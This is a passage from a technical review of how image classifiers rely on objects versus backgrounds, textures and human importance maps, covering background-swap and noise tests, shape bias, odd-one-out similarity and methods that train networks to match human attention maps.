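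The gap may also partly reflect how well a network handles edited images. Even with same-class backgrounds, MobileNetV3-Small's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the original images to 69.7%, while the most accurate network's fell only from 96.8% to 85.4%. A network that has trouble recognising a pasted object may rely more on the background, which would widen its gap. The test also misses background cues that affect only which label a network chooses within a broad class. If snow makes "husky" more probable than "beagle", either answer is still scored as "dog".

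Despite these weaknesses, this is probably the best evidence that higher accuracy goes with more reliance on the object. It measures the network's answers directly, and the trend appears even among networks with the same training data. But networks still depend considerably on backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead. Networks trained on the original nine-class images needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. Xiao and colleagues didn't test people on the pasted images. They note that most ImageNet photographs contain an object that a person can easily recognise, and infer from this that networks depend on backgrounds more than people do.

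The background test can be compared with attribution maps in one case. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than one trained on ordinary photographs. Its maps also highlighted more of the object, but Xiao and colleagues show this for only two images.

### Object focus in 326 networks

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the background swap to 326 published networks, including many transformers, which Xiao and colleagues hadn't tested. Some of these researchers also developed the deletion test for attribution maps. They call their measure object focus:

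object focus = 1 − background gap

The gap is written as a fraction, so a gap of 7 percentage points gives an object focus of 0.93. A standard ResNet-50, which has a top-1 accuracy of 76%, has this score. EVA02-B/14, a transformer with an accuracy of 88%, scores 0.97, so random backgrounds lower its accuracy by only about 3 points. Across all the networks, Hesse and colleagues found a positive and statistically significant rank correlation between accuracy and object focus. They describe object focus as strongly correlated with every other quality they measured except calibration error, which is the mismatch between a network's confidence and how often it is right.

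They summarise object focus as the fraction of decisions based on the object, but the formula doesn't measure that. A network that always answered "dog" would have the same accuracy with any background, so its object focus would be a perfect 1. This flaw favours weak networks, which have less accuracy to lose, so it can't explain why stronger networks scored higher. If anything, it makes the correlation look weaker than it should.

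Hesse and colleagues also compared networks that differ in training or design, using two groups of equal size for each comparison. An asterisk marks a difference in object focus with p < 0.05.

| First group → second group | Networks per group | Top-1 accuracy | Object focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent CNNs → transformers of similar size | 46 | 81% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.93* |
| Ordinary → adversarially trained | 11 | 82% → 74% | 0.94 → 0.93 |
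| Trained with labels → pretrained without labels, then fully retrained | 25 | 81% → 84% | 0.93 → 0.95* |
| Trained with labels → pretrained without labels, only last layer trained on ImageNet | 13 | 81% → 75% | 0.93 → 0.88 |
| Ordinary → B-cos | 12 | 77% → 75% | 0.93 → 0.90* |
| Ordinary → trained on images with text | 24 | 81% → 74% | 0.93 → 0.93 |

Higher accuracy often comes with greater object focus, but adversarial training and training with text each lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points while hardly changing object focus. A common cause could explain much of the overall correlation. For instance, pretraining on a large collection of images might improve both accuracy and object focus.

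Transformers' object focus was only one percentage point higher than that of CNNs of equal accuracy, and Hesse and colleagues warn that they had less control over this comparison than over the others. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that transformers' low alignment scores reflect greater reliance on the background. The attribution method is a more likely explanation for those scores.

B-cos networks have better attribution maps than ordinary networks, but random backgrounds reduce their accuracy more. Clear maps therefore don't guarantee that a network relies more on the object. Hesse and colleagues make a similar point about transformers pretrained without labels. These transformers' attention maps follow objects closely, but their object focus was low when only the last layer was trained on ImageNet. The attention maps may be misleading, or the new last layer may have learned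 to use background information that the rest of the network had stored.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

Pasting an object into a new scene changes many things at once. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) instead kept the scene and made part of it harder to see. They first built RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including ship, bird, car and dog. Crowd workers outlined the object in each photograph, along with attributes such as wheels, wings and floppy ears.

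The researchers then added random noise to either the object or the background in about 5,000 test images, ten times at each of seven strengths. If noise on the ship lowers a network's accuracy more than noise on the water does, the network is more sensitive to the ship.

Some networks withstand noise better than others wherever it is, so a simple difference in accuracy would be unfair. Let a_bg be the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

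RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average. Suppose one network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The average is 70%, and the largest possible difference is 60 points (100% against 40%), so the RFS is 20/60 = 0.33. A second network that scores 95% and 85% has a difference of only 10 points, but the largest possible difference is 20, so its RFS is 0.5. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the network is more sensitive to the background.

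Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a new last layer on the ten classes. All the networks then had an accuracy above 90%, but their RFS differed a lot:

- Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below that of ordinary ResNets. The size of the image changes that they had learned to withstand made little difference.
- Contrastive training, which teaches a network to match two views of one picture or a picture with its caption, lowered the RFS of both ResNets and transformers.
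- Transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets when the noise was weak, but theirs rose as the noise got stronger, while that of the ResNets stayed about the same.
- DeiTs, transformers trained only on ImageNet with heavily altered images, had a much lower RFS than ViTs trained on the larger version of ImageNet.

All the networks had high accuracy on the same task, so these differences are further evidence that accuracy doesn't determine how much a network relies on the object. The experiment can't show whether RFS rises with top-1 accuracy, because its design made the networks' accuracies similar.

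An adversarially trained network ranked first in the ClickMe comparison. If such networks rely relatively more on the background, their smoother gradients become a more plausible reason for the high ranking. However, Hesse and colleagues compared eleven adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones and found that, on average, the eleven lost almost no object focus. Only two of the eleven were ResNets, so the greater reliance on the background may be specific to ResNets or to noise.

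Noise adds texture to a picture as well as hiding what was there. On calm water, that texture may resemble gravel or fur, so a network could make a mistake even if it had not used the water as evidence. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also replaced backgrounds with plain grey. Adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, a contrastively trained network, again lost the most accuracy, so their low RFS isn't only a reaction to noise. When the researchers trained a new last layer on the grey-background pictures, only the transformers classified them about as well as ordinary photographs.

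A plain background is unusual too, and networks may respond differently to grey, black and white. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore places each object on a black background, a white one and one of random noise that varies most at coarse scales. If a network makes similar mistakes on all three, the missing scenery is a more likely cause than any one colour.

### Attribution maps missed the differences between networks

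Moayeri and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps for the networks in the noise test, kept the pixels above a threshold of 0.5 and measured their IoU with the object masks. The average IoU was similar across networks, even though their RFS differed greatly. The attribution score and the altered-image test therefore disagree in the most direct comparison of the two on the same networks.

The weaknesses of Grad-CAM and the IoU described earlier could have hidden the differences. The noise test could instead be at fault, but the results with grey backgrounds make this less likely, at least for the adversarially trained ResNets.

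The two methods agreed more about kinds of object than about networks. In the noise test, ships and birds had low foreground sensitivity across networks, and noise in the background often did more harm than noise on the object. Grad-CAM scores also differed much more between classes than between networks. Moayeri and colleagues looked at the ship and bird photographs whose maps matched the object worst. The maps highlighted water and coastline for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds. Attribution maps can evidently help find a shortcut in a particular group of photographs even if they are poor at ranking networks.

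### Shape and texture

All these tests concern location. To find out which properties a network uses, researchers can build pictures in which two properties point to different answers, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The network's shape bias is the share of its answers that follow the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

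People mostly go by shape in such pictures.

Hesse and colleagues compared 326 networks and found that more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. The correlation was strong among CNNs but weak among transformers. ResNet-50 scored 0.22. EVA02-B/14, a very accurate network, scored 0.34, which means it still followed texture about twice as often as shape.

Training method had a much larger effect on shape bias than accuracy did. Adversarially trained networks had an average shape bias of 0.72, compared with 0.29 for ordinary versions, but their top-1 accuracy was 8 percentage points lower. The networks closest to people in shape bias are therefore less accurate than many others. They also include ResNets of the kind that did worst in the noise test, so a network can use more human-like properties without relying more on the object.

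### Picking the odd one out

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks represent objects as similar when people judge them to be similar. They used 1.46 million answers that other researchers had collected from 5,301 people. For each answer, a person saw pictures of three objects and chose the one least like the other two. Given a speedboat, a canoe and a racing car, one person might choose the car because it isn't a boat, and another the canoe because it isn't fast.

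A network represents each picture as a list of numbers, x. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity of *i* and *j* = (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (length of xᵢ × length of xⱼ)

They took the most similar pair and counted the remaining picture as the network's choice. Random guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time. Because people often disagree with each other, no method could match more than about 67% of their choices.

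The correlation between this score and ImageNet accuracy was only 0.099, which means that accuracy accounts for about 1% of the variation between networks. Scores did correlate strongly with ImageNet accuracy in a control task, where the odd one out was the picture from a different broad CIFAR-100 category than the other two. The weak correlation therefore isn't due to accurate networks being bad at finding an odd one out. More accurate networks are better at sorting pictures into a dataset's categories, but their judgments of similarity are hardly any closer to people's.

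Scores depended more on the training method than on the network's design or ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-50 scored quite differently when trained with different objectives. Different designs trained with the same objective scored about the same, even when their ImageNet accuracies were far apart. Networks trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, scored substantially better. Among the models trained on images with text, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower.

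The networks may already contain much of the information people use. Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a linear transformation that reweighted and mixed the values in each network's representations to match people's choices. This substantially improved the match on pictures they had held back and on two other sets of human judgements.

The study of six vision transformers described earlier tested how easily people can understand a network's internal features, and performance didn't explain the differences between models. A feature can be easy to understand even if people don't use it, so this test overlaps only partly with the others.

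### Images built to divide the networks

Most classifiers and people label an ordinary photograph of a golden retriever the same way, so such photographs reveal little about how their judgements differ. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used a search program to adjust an image generator's inputs until two adversarially trained networks confidently gave the resulting picture different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

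Four networks were used to make the pictures. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made so that it and another network would disagree. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

The four networks' scores had to average about 50%, however human-like the networks were. For every picture, two of them gave opposite answers and people could choose only between those answers, so each choice matched one network and contradicted the other. The experiment does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, because a network with human-like judgements would have scored well above 50% and the others would have averaged below 50%.

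The 17 robust classifiers mentioned earlier give a fairer idea of how much models differ from people, because the search hadn't targeted them. They agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of choices on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images did not agree with people significantly more often. But a sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate correlation, and the result provides little evidence about ordinary classifiers because all 17 were adversarially trained.

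### Why the tests disagree

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, measured how closely tests of human likeness agree. For 80 networks with scores on 69 tests of behaviour and brain activity, the average correlation between tests was only 0.198. The two networks with the highest overall scores on the Brain-Score benchmark ranked 71st and 75th on its neural tests.

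Ahlert and colleagues also examined 42 networks with scores on both the odd-one-out task and the ClickMe comparison. The ClickMe scores had no significant correlation with any other test. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because they used a very strict threshold to allow for the many comparisons. With 42 networks, a correlation had to be at least about 0.5 to pass, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

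Measurement error also lowers correlations. If two tests each contain random error, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the differences in scores that isn't error. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.2. ClickMe scores depend on gradients, which did poorly in the deletion test, so their reliability as a measure of what networks use could be low. Ahlert and colleagues accordingly make their conclusion, that human likeness has several dimensions, depend on the assumption that the tests are sound.

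Even perfect tests could disagree, because they measure different things. Suppose a network recognises speedboats by the gloss of the whole hull. It would do well on the background swap, since the hull is still there after the water is replaced. It would get a lower ClickMe score if people had marked only the bow and the windscreen, and it would fail on an image of a car shape with the hull's glossy texture. The odd-one-out task would show that the network had placed the speedboat closer to a shiny car than to a canoe, but not where in the image it had found its information.

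This may also explain how more accurate networks can score higher on object focus while agreeing less with human importance maps. A network that relies less on the water and more on the boat scores higher on object focus, but its ClickMe score falls if it spreads that reliance over parts of the boat that people left unmarked. Alternatively, gradient maps may become less faithful as accuracy rises. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by scoring the same networks on object focus and on how much their attribution maps overlap with the whole object. If the networks rely more on the object, faithful maps should overlap with it more, even as agreement with the parts people marked declines.

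## What happens when models are trained to match human regions?

Models can improve in both ImageNet accuracy and agreement with human importance maps when training rewards both, so there is no necessary trade-off between them. However, the retrained networks may rely on human regions less than their attribution maps suggest, because agreement is often measured with the same kind of map used in training.

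### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues call their training method the neural harmonizer. It penalises a network when its vanilla gradient for a photograph differs from the photograph's ClickMe map. If *g* is the gradient map, *h* the human importance map and θ the network's weights, then

loss = λ₁ × Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + cross-entropy + λ₂ × Σ θ²

The gradient map *g* is itself a derivative, so each training step requires computing a second derivative. In principle, any differentiable attribution method could replace *g*.

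Pᵢ is level *i* of a Gaussian pyramid. Level 1 is the map itself, and each level after that is a blurred, shrunken copy of the one before. ClickMe maps aren't accurate to the pixel, so a network shouldn't be penalized much for a bright spot slightly to one side of a player's mark. At the coarser levels, the spot and the mark nearly coincide.

The function *z* standardises each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in overall size. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only regions of above-average importance remain. For example, people might rate four patches of a photograph (water, water, stern and bow) 0, 0, 1 and 3 for importance. Standardising gives −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63, and the positive part is 0, 0, 0 and 1.63. A network with gradients of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.03 gets the same result, so its penalty is zero. If its gradients are 0.03, 0.01,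 0 and 0, the positive part is 1.63, 0, 0 and 0, and the penalty is about 2.3.

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the map penalty and weight decay.

### Alignment and accuracy after harmonizing

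Fel and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a ViT on all the ImageNet training photographs. They applied the map penalty only to those with a ClickMe map, which make up at most about 15% of the set.

The ViT's alignment score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, nearly twice that of DenseNet121, the best of the ordinary networks. The ViT's top-1 accuracy also rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned, but its accuracy hardly changed.

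Even one such network would show that higher alignment needn't reduce accuracy. There may still be a tradeoff at the highest accuracies, because none of the four harmonized networks exceeded ConvNeXt's accuracy of 85.8%. Fel and colleagues didn't harmonize very large models such as CLIP because of the cost.

The human maps may not account for all of the accuracy gains. As a check, Fel and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet50 with the same settings but without the map penalty, and both matched their published accuracy. They don't report this check for the ViT, so part of its 4% gain could come from better training settings.

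### Training on the measure

The main objection to the alignment result is that the harmonizer's loss and the alignment score both compare gradients with ClickMe maps. A large rise in the alignment score shows that the training worked, but the gradients may have changed more than the network's reliance on different parts of the photograph. For example, training could add a fine ripple to the speedboat score, like the earlier one, that depends on pixels on the bow. The map would then be bright on the bow while the network still recognised the boat by the water. The harmonizer probably doesn't produce anything so artificial, but its loss would reward it. The chest X-ray networks described earlier show how far training can change a map without reducing accuracy.

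The photographs used for training and scoring may also overlap. The harmonizer trained on ClickMe maps from ImageNet's training set, and the maps used for scoring may come from the same set. If they do, the 72.6% may partly reflect training on human maps of the same photographs.

### Measures outside the training objective

Clicktionary has its own photographs and human maps, and harmonized networks agreed better with those too, so it's unlikely that they had merely memorised ClickMe maps. But the comparison still uses gradients, so the main objection still applies. Fel and colleagues also list MobileNetV1, but not the ViT, among the harmonized networks in this test, so the network with the largest reported gain may be missing.

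The timed animal experiment is better evidence because it uses the networks' answers. The harmonized ViT came close to the human curve, although its training included no human responses to partly hidden pictures. If only its derivatives had changed, it should not have become better at recognising animals from the parts that people had marked. Comparing it with a ViT trained with the same settings but without human maps would make this more convincing, because those settings included mixup, which blends pairs of training photographs and might by itself help a network recognise incomplete pictures.

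Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks also avoided the trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and predicting the responses of monkey neurons. This test is likely to favour the harmonizer because the recorded neurons responded more strongly to faces and ClickMe players tended to select them.

The correlation between attention rollout and the ClickMe maps, by contrast, hardly changed, going from 0.393 to 0.38. Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer changes how the ViT turns visual information into a decision, but not where it attends. They may be right, but one would expect the same result if training had mainly changed the gradients, and only the timed experiment gives much reason to prefer their explanation.

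### Harmonized networks on learning tasks

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested whether harmonized networks also generalise like people. In one task, 91 people saw 120 pictures and decided which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each as a gift. The right answer depended on a hidden property that people learned from feedback, such as how metallic the object was. In the other task, 82 people chose between pairs of pictures to collect rewards that depended on a similar property.

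For each network, the researchers trained a simple linear model on the network's representations of the pictures from earlier trials. They then measured how well the linear model's estimates for the next picture predicted what the person chose:

R² = 1 − (prediction error of the model / prediction error of random guessing)

The error here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to people's actual choices. A score of 0 means the network predicts those choices no better than guessing.

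Some harmonized networks predicted people's choices better than ordinary networks with the same design and training data, but others didn't. On average, the harmonized networks did better at the tasks themselves. The harmonizer therefore seems to have made the representations more useful without making them consistently more human-like. All the harmonized networks also separated pictures of different kinds of object less clearly than their ordinary versions did.

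Among the networks with ClickMe scores, those scores correlated at −0.48 with how well the networks predicted human choices. Demircan and colleagues suggest that agreement with people about pixels may conflict with agreement about meaning. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this because the networks also differed in training data, and those trained on more images predicted choices better.

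Despite these results, harmonized networks may still use the regions people marked. A network could rely on the windscreen of a speedboat, as people do, and still represent the speedboat as more similar to a greenhouse than to a canoe. The tasks test how a network represents objects, which the harmonizer's loss doesn't directly address.

### Penalising evidence outside the object

*Where Not to Learn* describes a method that uses object masks and changes the photograph during training. It divides each photograph into 50 regions and scores a set of regions *S* by

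F(S) = p(label | only *S* visible) + 1 − p(label | *S* hidden)

The score is close to 2 if the network recognises the boat from *S* alone and fails to recognise it without *S*. A search adds regions one at a time to find a small set with a high score.

If the first region lies outside the object mask, its score becomes a penalty. Each later region outside the mask adds a penalty equal to the amount by which it raised the score of the set. If the first region is a patch of water, the network can reduce that penalty by becoming less confident when it is shown only the patch, or more confident when the patch is missing. Both change the network's outputs and not just a derivative, so the objection about training on the measure is weaker here. The network could still treat masked pictures differently from whole ones.

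The method applies the penalties at every tenth training step, and only to photographs that the network already classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence. The confidence threshold keeps the penalties from interfering with photographs the network hasn't yet learned.

Masks could raise accuracy even without an attribution penalty, so the experiments include two controls that use the same masks only to edit the training photographs. One replaces some backgrounds with a plain colour, and the other pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The table shows top-1 accuracy, averaged over three training runs, on ImageNet-S and on Saliency-Bench, a collection of everyday scenes with object masks.

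| Photographs | Network | Plain fine-tuning | Backgrounds removed | Backgrounds swapped | Attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | CLIP | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S | ViT | 79.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-S | ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% |
| Saliency-Bench | CLIP | 61.6% | 64.4% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Saliency-Bench | ViT | 53.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
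| Saliency-Bench | ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.9% |

The attribution penalty beat plain fine-tuning in all six cases, but at least one control beat the penalty in three of them. For the ImageNet-S ViT, the penalty led the controls partly because both controls lowered accuracy, and it improved on plain fine-tuning by only 0.4 percentage points. The ImageNet-S result for ResNet-101 is the clearest sign that the penalty adds a benefit beyond that of the masks alone.

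Whether better alignment lowers accuracy depends on the method and the network. Two older methods, XIL and MEGL, penalise gradient-based attribution maps that differ from the mask. With the ImageNet-S ViT, they raised the pointing-game score from 87% to about 91% but lowered accuracy from 79% to about 70%. With ResNet-101, both alignment and accuracy rose.

### Checking with other attribution methods

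*Where Not to Learn* also scores the Saliency-Bench networks with two types of attribution method that the new penalty doesn't use. One is RISE, which hides random parts of the image. The other is gradient-based, either Grad-CAM (for ResNet-101) or the related Grad-ECLIP (for CLIP and the ViT). Each cell shows the pointing-game score after plain fine-tuning and after training with the penalty.

| Network | Method used in training | RISE | Gradient-based method |
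|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.7% → 47.3% | 24.0% → 25.3% | 33.5% → 32.9% |
| ViT | 49.3% → 50.3% | 38.0% → 42.0% | 34.0% → 35.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 45.3% → 56.0% | 40.3% → 46.0% | 37.9% → 48.9% |

ResNet-101 gains substantially under all three methods, which suggests that more than one kind of map changed. The gains for CLIP and the ViT are mostly too small to mean much with three runs each. The ViT's one-point rise in the first column, for example, is far smaller than the 6.5-point standard deviation between its plain fine-tuning runs. According to the paper, even agreement among several methods doesn't prove that the network relies on the object.

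The evidence on robustness is mixed. In a single run, adding random noise to the photographs reduced ResNet-101's accuracy from 40.6% to 12.2% after plain fine-tuning, but only from 55.9% to 45.7% after training with the penalty. On the noisy photographs, CLIP was still more accurate with the penalty than without it (61.6% against 60.0%), but the version trained with the penalty lost more of its original accuracy.

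### Do better maps cause better accuracy?

If these methods worked by moving a network's reliance to the right region, the networks whose maps improved most should also generalise best. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) examines this with several methods that use experts' masks to train networks to ignore distracting features. The methods improved performance when the test images differed from the training images, but how much a method corrected the attribution maps did not correspond strongly to how well the network generalised. The paper suggests that the causes of poor generalisation may not always be tied to a location in the image. For example, a shortcut based on the object's texture would remain even after every map had moved onto the object.

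*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides another reason for caution. The researchers trained classifiers on four photograph collections to make their Grad-CAM maps match three different targets. One target came from Segment Anything, a general-purpose program that outlines objects. Another was the brightness of each pixel, which is a poor guide to where the object is. The third came from a second network that learned which regions the classifier needed.

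| Target for the map | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 80.3% | 99.95% | 81.8% |
| Segment Anything | 85.5% | 77.7% | 99.80% | 79.7% |
| Pixel brightness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 99.86% | 80.1% |
| Learned masks | 86.9% | 80.2% | 99.98% | 82.5% |

Training maps to match brightness gave higher accuracy than training them to match the segmentation program's masks on all four collections, and on VOC2007 it did as well as using the learned masks. A gain in accuracy after map training therefore does not by itself show that the map directed the network to the object. The gain may come from a general effect of the extra penalty, such as less overfitting. The segmentation results also show that poor masks can do harm.

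Hong and colleagues also trained on one collection and tested on another. Learned masks gave the highest accuracy of five methods in 8 of 12 such tests, but did worse than ordinary training in the other four.

### Human fixations and a shuffled control

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tested for such general effects with mismatched human maps. The experiment used SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse movements to approximate where people look in a picture. Knights fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 of these pictures so that its attention rollout matched the human maps. A control network had the same training, except that each picture was paired with another picture's human map. The control could learn that people tend to look near the centre, but not what they look at in a particular scene.

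The tuned ViT agreed with human fixations better than both the original and the control on all five measures. Knights also measured three human tendencies on 5,000 other pictures: to look more at people and animals than at inanimate things, to look more at small objects than at large ones, and to concentrate on a few places. The first two rows below show differences in attention per unit of area. The third shows entropy, which is lower when attention is more concentrated.

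| Measure | People | Original ViT | Shuffled control | Tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate minus inanimate | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small minus large | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Entropy, in bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

The changes move the tuned network slightly closer to humans. A perfectly even map would have an entropy of 15.61 bits, so the tuned network's attention is still spread over most of the picture. The control's preference for animate things also rose about half as much as the tuned network's, presumably because people and animals tend to be near the centre.

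Knights argues that the network did more than learn to copy fixation maps, because its training never mentioned animals or object size. The strongest evidence offered is the network's change from preferring large objects to preferring small ones. But the fixation maps already contain preferences for animals and small objects, so a network that learned to reproduce such maps on new pictures would acquire those preferences.

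Accuracy stayed the same on ImageNet, ImageNet-C (photographs with added distortions such as fog and noise) and ObjectNet (objects seen from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds). The Bayes factors in favour of equal accuracy were 222, 243 and 89, respectively. A factor of 222 means the results were 222 times more probable if the two networks were equally accurate than if they weren't.

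The training design makes this result less surprising. A second term in the loss penalised any change in the final class token, and Knights froze the layer that turns this token into class scores, so the training discouraged any change in the network's answers. A network that gives the same answers as before to every photograph, including edited ones, relies on the same regions as before, whatever its attention map looks like. The experiment shows that a ViT's attention can become slightly more human-like without a loss of accuracy or robustness, but it gives little reason to think that the basis of its decisions changed.

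When Knights applied a similar procedure to a ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM instead of rollout, the correlation with human fixations fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes this to CNNs' lack of separate attention weights. But the training was supposed to raise the correlation, so its fall suggests that the optimisation failed. CNNs can learn from human maps under other conditions, since the harmonizer improved both the alignment and the accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet50.
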